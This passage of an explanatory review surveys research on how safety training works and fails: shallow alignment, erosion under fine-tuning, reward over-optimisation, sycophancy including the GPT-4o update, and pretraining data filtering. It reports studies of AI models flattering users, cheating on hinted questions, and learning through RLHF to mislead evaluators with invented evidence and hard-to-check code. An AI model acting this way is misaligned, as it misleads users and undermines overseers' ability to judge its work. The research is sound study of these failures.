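*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar improvement from a staged form of DPO. Across three models, the staged form suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total as standard DPO. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, where shallow training has usually lost its effect, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the same measure.

Even standard safety training may affect more than the opening words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that models' internal states distinguished harmful answers from harmless ones more clearly as the answers got longer. The signal was clearest when the researchers inserted the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn. A model's internal states may therefore mark an answer as harmful while the model is still writing it. That doesn't mean training has removed the ability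 to write such answers, but it gives developers a signal they can use.

### The effect of harmless fine-tuning

Developers and their customers often fine-tune a finished model for a particular job. Even benign fine-tuning, which uses harmless data and isn't meant to change the model's safety behaviour, can erode that behaviour. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both chat models on three ordinary tasks and then measured how often they gave harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 1.5 percent for Llama and 1.8 percent for Gemma.

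| New task | Llama: standard fine-tuning | Llama: first tokens protected | Gemma: standard fine-tuning | Gemma: first tokens protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising conversations | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

The protected version penalises changes to the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens much more than changes to those of later tokens. It prevented most of the increase for Llama, which supports the idea that fine-tuning had undone a correction concentrated in the first few tokens. The protection reduced performance only slightly on most of the tasks, although Llama's accuracy on the mathematics problems was 37.4 percent with it and 41.7 percent without it.

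Gemma's safety barely changed even without protection, so erosion is a risk but not inevitable. How much safety erodes also depends on the new data. Teaching Llama to summarise conversations damaged its safety far more than teaching it mathematics did.

### Do models return to their pretraining?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) offer a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They argue that language models are elastic, meaning that after a correction they tend to move back towards the behaviour they learned in pretraining. They start from the connection between prediction and compression. An ideal code uses −log₂ *p* bits for a token to which the model gives probability *p*, so a token with probability 0.02 takes 5.6 bits and one with probability 0.04 takes 4.6. Lowering the next-token loss is therefore the same as compressing the text into fewer bits.

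The researchers then treat a model that has gone through several training stages as a single compressor for all of its data. Its capacity is limited, so it can't fit every dataset perfectly, and larger datasets count for more in the total. Suppose a developer adds a small amount of new data. The best code for the new total fits both the pretraining data and the correction data slightly worse, but the much smaller correction dataset suffers far more. Up to constant factors, the result is

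$$|D_{\mathrm{pre}}|\,\Delta_{\mathrm{pre}} \approx |D_{\mathrm{corr}}|\,\Delta_{\mathrm{corr}}$$

where |D| is the size of a dataset and Δ is the increase in the KL divergence between the model and that dataset. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger, new data that moves the model 0.0001 nats away from it would move the model about 1 nat away from the correction data. The researchers compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

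This would explain why a little fine-tuning can undo a correction and leave most other abilities intact. But the argument treats all the data as one pool, as if its order didn't matter. In real training, recent data has a much larger influence; otherwise a few thousand examples could hardly have corrected the model. The proof also shows only that the model's fit to the correction data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data. It doesn't show that the model moves back towards the pretraining data, because the fit to that data is also predicted to get slightly worse. Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limitation is their assumption about how probability is distributed within each dataset.

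In the first of two tests of this idea, they saved three versions of a model at successive points during supervised fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The losses also come from different sets of answers, and some text is easier to predict, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed more easily.

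The second test is more convincing. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but their scores fell faster and ended lower than those of models trained on fewer. A higher starting point can explain the faster fall but not the lower final scores. The decline then levelled off, which the researchers interpret as the model approaching its pretraining behaviour.

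The initial fall was also faster in larger Qwen models (the range was 0.5 to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama trained on more text (3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion). If this trend continued, corrections would become more fragile as models grew. However, larger models generally learn faster from a few examples of any kind, so their faster decline may not be a return to pretrained behavior.

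### Making suppression last

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared how well different corrections survive later training. They first deliberately gave models a fault. In one experiment, they used 2,000 multiple-choice questions to teach a model to cheat by following hints that pointed to a wrong answer. They then corrected it with SFT, GRPO or PEARL, a new variant of GRPO.

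PEARL makes the model continue from partway through bad answers and rewards it for recovering. This resembles Qi and colleagues' artificial examples, but the model has to produce the recovery itself. The table gives the cheating rates for GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. The rate is the share of questions that the model answered correctly without a hint but answered with the hint's wrong suggestion when it saw one.

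| Correction | After correction | After 6,000 harmless reasoning examples | After 2,000 new cheating examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 21.8% |

The harmless data roughly doubled the cheating rate in every case, but PEARL's remained by far the lowest. The original 2,000 examples had raised the cheating rate to 70.3 percent, so the last column suggests that the corrected models didn't relearn to cheat more readily than they had first learned to. That counts against the simplest version of the suppression account, in which the ability stays intact and returns after a little training. The comparison is rough, because the two rounds of training may have used different settings.

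In another experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions 29.5 percent of the time. SFT on general safety data lowered this rate to 3.8 percent, but training on 18,000 more examples of insecure code raised it to 14.8 percent. When the team used GRPO instead of SFT, the additional insecure code raised the rate from 3.2 to 6.3 percent. With PEARL, the rate stayed below 2 percent throughout. Harmless reasoning data hardly changed the results in this experiment.

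In the smaller Qwen3-4B, however, SFT held up better than PEARL against 2,000 new cheating examples, probably because its training data directly targeted the hints. The larger limitation is that the researchers had added these faults by fine-tuning. A habit learned from a few thousand examples may be much easier to correct than one learned from trillions of tokens.

### Does post-training teach only style?

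If post-training leaves most of a model's abilities intact, it may mainly change how the model presents them. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) call this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to align a model.

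"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reinforcement learning. The researchers took 750 from online sources such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow and prepared most of the rest. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43 percent of the time. Against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, the figure was 65 percent.

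This result shows that a strong base model can learn to answer requests from very few examples. It doesn't show that training on ratings adds little, because DaVinci003 started from a different base model. The percentages also include ties, and people comparing chat answers may give a lot of weight to style. LIMA's safety results were less impressive: with 13 safety examples in its training data, it responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 that had malicious intent.

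Results differ on tests with objective answers. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on increasing numbers of examples. Performance followed a power law, which means each doubling of the data brought a similar proportional improvement. In mathematics and multi-step reasoning, a handful of examples taught the models the right style but left considerable room for improvement. Post-training could also help models use new knowledge. The paper calls the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification".

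Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that supporters have used three kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is enough, and that a good prompt is enough. None of these implies the others. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) notes that such studies show how much superficial methods can achieve, not that alignment is entirely superficial.

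Longer reinforcement learning has reopened the question. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes a disagreement over whether reinforcement learning teaches new strategies or only makes existing ones more common. Some researchers found that a trained model solves more problems than its base model in the first few attempts, but that the base model catches up given enough attempts. Others report that prolonged training produces solutions the base model doesn't find even with extensive sampling. This disagreement is hard to settle in a normal language model because a strategy that never appeared in testing may have been absent or just very unlikely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) also describes earlier results as divided.

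Even if reinforcement learning teaches new strategies, it may not remove old ones. For example, a model could learn a new way to solve equations and still keep every neuron that promotes toxic text.

### How far the evidence applies to large-scale RLHF

Most of the evidence from model internals comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained with DPO or supervised fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues' DPO run converged after about 6,000 pairs, whereas a major developer may train a far larger model over many rounds of feedback. Qi and colleagues tested chat models that Meta and Google had released, so their results are more directly relevant, but those models had 7 billion parameters and date from early 2024 or before.

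The choice of algorithm may also matter. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a finding that PPO and GRPO increase activity inside a network and spread it over more connections, while DPO's effects are weaker or inconsistent. RLHF with PPO may therefore change a model more deeply than the DPO experiments suggest. But more activity isn't evidence that training removed what pretraining taught, and several other studies the paper cites found that post-training mostly reuses mechanisms already in the model.

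RLHF's objective also gives reason to expect suppression at any scale. Ideal RLHF only reweights the reference model's answers. That result concerns outputs, so it doesn't rule out internal erasure, but the KL penalty doesn't reward erasing anything that helps the model stay close to the reference model. InstructGPT's added pretraining term also rewards preserving what the model learned from the original corpus.

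## What errors does training on ratings introduce?

Training on ratings can also give a model new faults or make existing ones worse. Suppose a user writes that antibiotics cure colds and asks which one to take. A rater who shares this belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it, which is the rater's error. The reward model can also be wrong when the raters judge well. For example, it may have learned that they usually choose longer answers, and so give a high score to a padded one that none of them would like. The optimiser, the algorithm that trains the policy, can make either error worse by turning a behaviour that earns slightly more reward into one the model shows almost every time. New comparisons can correct the reward model's errors about what raters prefer, but not the raters' own errors.

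### Over-optimisation

If training against a reward model goes on long enough, its score keeps rising while the answers get worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Tracking it with human judges would take a very large number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the truth.

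The researchers used InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters, as their gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest, and then optimised a policy against each proxy. They could therefore compare the proxy's score with the true score from the gold model at every point in training.

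The proxy's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{init}})}$$

where R is the gain in true reward since the start of training and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve, and this β is not the weight on the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast the early gains come and β how fast they erode.

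If α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the slope of the curve is 0.5 − 0.5 ln d, which is zero when d is e, or about 2.72. The true reward therefore peaks at 1.36, at a divergence of 7.4 nats. It falls back to zero when ln d is 2, at a divergence of 54.6 nats, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was before training.

| KL divergence (nats) | 1 | 7.4 | 20 | 54.6 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
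| True reward | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.12 | 0 | −1.51 |

Under the formula, the gain falls back to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at which it peaks, whatever the constants are, so a developer who stops training slightly past the peak loses little of the gain.

Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to their results rather than deriving it from theory, and they note that it probably fails very close to the starting point. Best-of-n sampling followed a slightly different curve, R = d(α − βd). They chose that curve using results with up to 1,000 samples per prompt and then tested it with up to 60,000, which gives better evidence than fitting a curve to all the results at once.

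Larger proxies allowed more optimization before the gold score began to fall. In reinforcement learning, α hardly depended on the proxy's size, while β fell steadily as the proxy grew. If β in the illustration fell from 0.5 to 0.4, the gold score would peak at 20 nats instead of 7.4, and its peak would rise from 1.36 to 1.79. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, and its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

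Random error in the proxy explains part of this. Suppose a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average. Such noise makes gains smaller than they look, but it can't make the true reward fall, because answers with higher scores are still better on average.

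Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy then writes answers much longer than any in the data. In other experiments, they had seen optimised policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it is still prone to over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula fits DPO-style training when GPT-4's judgements stand in for the true reward. Adding a correction for length did not remove over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

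### Limiting over-optimisation

The simplest remedy is a stronger KL penalty. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping because it could prevent the decline but did not raise the peak. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

A developer still has to decide how far to let the policy move. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate this to the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They find that the achievable gain grows roughly as

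$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\,K)}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. The logarithm has a simple origin. The best of n random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers.

The permitted divergence should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1 million doubles the logarithm, so it justifies about twice the divergence and raises the achievable gain by only about 41 percent. The derivation assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, which is unrealistic, but the formula accounted for 97 to 99 percent of the variation in the experiments. Those experiments used best-of-n sampling and a direct reweighting of answers, so they are less informative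 about PPO.

The choice of answers to compare matters as well as the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model trained on fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers, would add βd ln k to the true reward. In the illustration, two rounds would raise the 1.36 at the peak to 2.30. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. The extra rounds would not reduce the losses from random noise.

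In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse old ratings to avoid the cost of collecting new ones. They point out that if a reward model can't represent human preferences exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the SFT model's answers won't make it accurate on the answers the policy produces later.

One method pauses training from time to time and refits the reward model to the original comparisons, giving each comparison a new weight. For each of the two answers in a comparison, it divides the current policy's probability of giving that answer by the SFT model's, then multiplies the two ratios to get the weight. If the policy has become three times as likely to give one answer and half as likely to give the other, the comparison gets a weight of 1.5. In tests on summaries and chatbot answers, the resulting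 policies did better than those from standard PPO, DPO and two related methods.

These weights can become extreme. If the policy makes every token of a 100-token answer 10 percent more likely, the ratio for that answer is about 14,000, and a few comparisons could dominate the refitting. Raising the weights to a power below 1 reduces this problem but introduces some bias. Reweighting also can't supply judgements about kinds of answer missing from the original data, whereas fresh comparisons can.

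Other methods change the reward model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists methods that estimate how uncertain each score is, retrain the reward model to make it more robust, or merge several models into one. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that developers need to combine approaches, because optimising less strongly doesn't repair an unreliable reward, and a better reward can still fail under very strong optimisation.

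None of this accounts for raters' errors, because Gao and colleagues' gold model was correct by definition. They name this as the main limitation of their study.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it should correct them. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When the user replied to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants sometimes abandoned correct answers. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 percent of questions. In another test, accuracy fell by as much as 27 percent when the user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer. The assistants were also more positive about a poem or argument if the user claimed to like it.

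To find out whether ratings encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and used those differences to predict which answer the rater had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percent, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

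The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned a similar mixture. Sharma and colleagues tested it on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive, sycophantic answer that endorsed the misconception. The test was demanding because each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The reward model scored this answer above a correction without an explanation 95 percent of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation highest, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic answer highest 45 percent of the time. Crowd-workers without internet access also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

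Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. Two kinds of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, while best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers, reduced two of the three kinds tested. Even a flawed reward can therefore reduce sycophancy, though less than an accurate one would. In another test, researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and picked the best of 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75 percent of the answers picked using Claude 2's reward model were sycophantic, compared with about 25 percent using a perfect judge of truth.

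### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case of sycophancy in a released product began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished the rollout the next day, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

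OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback. A fuller account published on 2 May 2025, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, reports that the updated model flattered people, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users may also give an answer a thumbs-up because it agrees with them. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

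OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor safeguard because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback as the new reward. If users enjoy agreement, both measures improve as the model becomes more sycophantic. OpenAI has promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good.

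The two accounts are useful, but they come from OpenAI, the company responsible, which calls its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data but kept the other changes, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the ratings.

### How much sycophancy comes from ratings?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measures raters' preference for agreement directly. The researchers graded answers from three collections of human comparisons, counting agreement as sycophantic only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. The share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer exceeded the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers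 to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment.

Some of that preference is harmless, because it was often strongest where the user was right. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The preference therefore seems to depend heavily on who the raters are and what they are asked to do. Chatbot Arena's voters are in much the same position as ChatGPT users pressing a thumbs-up button, so the Chatbot Arena result fits OpenAI's explanation.

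A weak preference can still have a large effect. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that, for the best policy under a KL penalty, optimisation makes sycophancy more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average value of e^(r/β) than correcting ones, where r is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. When optimisation is weak, the condition reduces to agreeing answers having a higher average reward.

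Training on ratings can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the model. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time and corrects it otherwise, and raters prefer the agreeing answer 55 percent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this preference corresponds to a reward gap of ln(55/45), or about 0.20. With a KL penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, which raises the rate of agreement to 76 percent. Real training may stop well short of this optimum.

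The effect also depends on how often the model agrees with false beliefs before optimisation. If it almost never does, there is little to amplify. Average rewards don't fully predict the effect, because under strong optimisation a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can outweigh many ordinary ones. Shapira and colleagues found that reward gaps in favour of agreement were common in their experiments, and that gaps changed the model's behaviour in every setup. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising above its initial level.

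There is good evidence that ratings are not the only cause. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (SmolLM3, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. The table shows scores averaged across the three models.

| Test (higher is more sycophantic) | Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
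|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer under pressure | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Protects the user's self-image | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, which raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Sharma and colleagues had also found sycophancy at the start of Claude 2's reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training and included all the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy.

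This weakens the claim that RLHF is the main source of sycophancy, but it doesn't rule out human ratings as a cause. The Tülu and Olmo recipes use synthetic comparisons, so the study provides little evidence about training on ordinary users' votes. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger models that had already gone through preference training, and it may have passed on their sycophancy. In all three models' preference data, the chosen answers also scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy.

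Replacing raters with AI judges or automatic checks doesn't reliably solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting scores. Criteria that emphasised these values led to about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble, so the result shows only that AI judges can encourage sycophancy.

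The largest increase in how often Olmo 3 sided with the user's opinion, from 81.8 to 93.5 percent, came during the final training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Olmo recipe also uses a language model to score chat answers, so the programs that verify answers may not have caused the increase, though a program that checks a sum would not penalise flattery.

Some sycophancy arises only when people use the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 points. Better ratings alone may not prevent this, because the same model behaves differently once it has information about the user.

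### Answers that mislead evaluators

A sycophantic answer appeals to what a person already believes. A model can also learn to make its mistakes harder to find. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on tasks with known answers, so they could measure correctness and human approval separately.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could write tests and run it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

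The researchers used PPO to train the 7-billion-parameter models. For reading, they used one reward model based on careful human judgements of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the evaluators' judgements, close to the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

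RLHF raised human approval by 6 to 14 points but barely improved correctness. The evaluators' error rate rose in all three experiments. The last column gives the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
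|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

When RLHF used the task-specific reward, the evaluators did worse than chance. They were no less careful with the outputs from after RLHF. In the programming task, they spent an average of 558 seconds on these outputs, compared with 540 on those from before, and wrote slightly more tests.

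Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent, and the invented evidence was more convincing and in one case included made-up statistics. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic. Some wrong programs passed every test that the evaluators wrote, even though those tests were not used in training.

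When the researchers rewarded actual correctness, the models were correct more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. PPO could therefore produce better answers, and the problem was a reward that shared the evaluators' weaknesses. Automatic checks are also limited by what they measure, since the model learned to pass two simple tests without learning to write correct programs.

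Evaluators with more time or expertise would presumably catch more of these errors, but Wen and colleagues varied neither. The time limits were tight for such long passages, though they point out that much real feedback comes from untrained users who spend about a minute on each judgement.

AI systems could also help raters by criticising an answer or debating its merits. Wen and colleagues recommend this kind of help but note that most studies of it had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors. A critic that finds only obvious mistakes would leave the misleading ones in place. A simpler method of automatic detection, a probe of the model's internal states, identified flawed code from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly but did little better than chance on the RLHF-trained one.

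### Loss of variety and calibration

Optimisation can cause problems, such as a loss of variety, even when raters and the reward model make no mistakes. In the earlier three-answer example, a weaker KL penalty made the policy give the top answer almost every time, although the other answers might have suited some users. Robert Kirk and colleagues found in 2023 that RLHF made language models' outputs considerably less varied than supervised fine-tuning did, but also helped the models cope with unfamiliar inputs. Sharma and colleagues cite that work as evidence that variety depends on the choice of algorithm.

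A stronger KL penalty preserves more variety in the model's responses but gives up some reward. The extra variety may be worth the lower reward when a user asks for story ideas, but it isn't when a user asks for a sum, which has only one right answer.

The other problem is a loss of calibration. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives a 70 percent probability are right 70 percent of the time. Suppose a model does this on a set of questions with two possible answers, giving its favoured answer 70 percent each time, and can't tell which ones it gets wrong. A perfect rater gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the favoured answer scores 0.7 on average and the other 0.3. With β at 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by e⁴, or about 55. Its probability rises from 70 to 99 percent, but it is still right only 70 percent of the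 time.

In OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 Technical Report, the base model's probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched how often it was right. Post-training made the match clearly worse. The comparison covers all of post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ratings.

A different reward can encourage honest estimates. Suppose the model also states its confidence and loses points equal to the square of the difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it is right 70 percent of the time, it loses an average of 0.21 points by stating 70 percent and 0.29 by stating 99 percent. This reward discourages overconfidence only on questions where a person or program can establish the right answer.

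## How can the training data be corrected instead, and at what cost?

Developers can also correct a model by changing the text it learns from, before any rater has seen its answers. Suppose a web page claims that the moon is hollow. A developer could remove the page, rewrite it as an explanation of where the claim came from, label it as unreliable, or keep it and add pages that describe the moon correctly.

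Next-token training makes a model match its corpus, so all four operations change what the model has to match. In the earlier example, 10 of the corpus's 100 statements about the moon called it "hollow", and training pulled the probability of that word towards 10 percent. Removing five of the ten false statements would lower that target to 5 in 95, or 5.3 percent. Reaching the same percentage by adding text would take 90 more true statements, making it 10 in 190. Removal is far more efficient when a fault is rare, as long as the developer can find it.

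Labelling leaves the false pages in the corpus but adds a warning to the start of each one, so the model can learn to expect the false claim after the warning and the true one without it. Conditional training applies this idea more broadly. Developers mark each passage as good or bad, then prompt the trained model for good text. The model still learns the false claim, which can be useful because a model trained without the claim would be less able to explain what is wrong with it. Rewriting the false pages also keeps their subject in the corpus, but the new text is only as reliable as its author, which at this scale is usually another language model.

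### Removing a body of knowledge

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested removing training data about biology that could help someone create a biological threat. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. They measured dangerous knowledge indirectly, using WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that tend to accompany such knowledge.

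Their filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms, which a language model had extracted from research papers on the target topics. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90 percent of the total, stay in the corpus. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then estimates the probability that each remaining document covers a target topic. Running the word search first saves money because it takes very little computation.

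The researchers compared two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses only the list of terms and removes every document it flags. It removed 8.4 percent of pretraining documents and 9.4 percent of midtraining documents. The weak filter works the same way in pretraining but adds the classifier in midtraining, where it removed 5.0 percent. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

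| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target knowledge, four options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Target knowledge, each option scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the filtered models could not compare the options, they did no better, or barely better, on the target questions than the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Their higher scores when shown all four options may come from clues in the wording. On the original benchmark, for example, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. The researchers excluded 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but subtler clues may remain.

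General ability hardly changed. The strong filter lowered the average score by half a point, and the weak filter raised it by almost two points. Nearly all of that gain came from one reading test, so it is probably not a real benefit of filtering.

These averages could still hide losses in narrower subjects, because much of the removed text was harmless. A larger language model classified only about 11 percent of roughly 75,000 web documents flagged by the list of terms as being on the target topics. Even the weak filter removed a news report on oil prices and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cut short by the Covid-19 pandemic. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates and expect better classifiers to lower those rates.

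### How well the removal lasts

The team compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text and preserves it on harmless text. They did not test RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering compares with it.

Filtering and circuit breaking worked about equally well before any further training. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the target questions stayed the same. The researchers also tried to teach the models the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with existing post-training safeguards.

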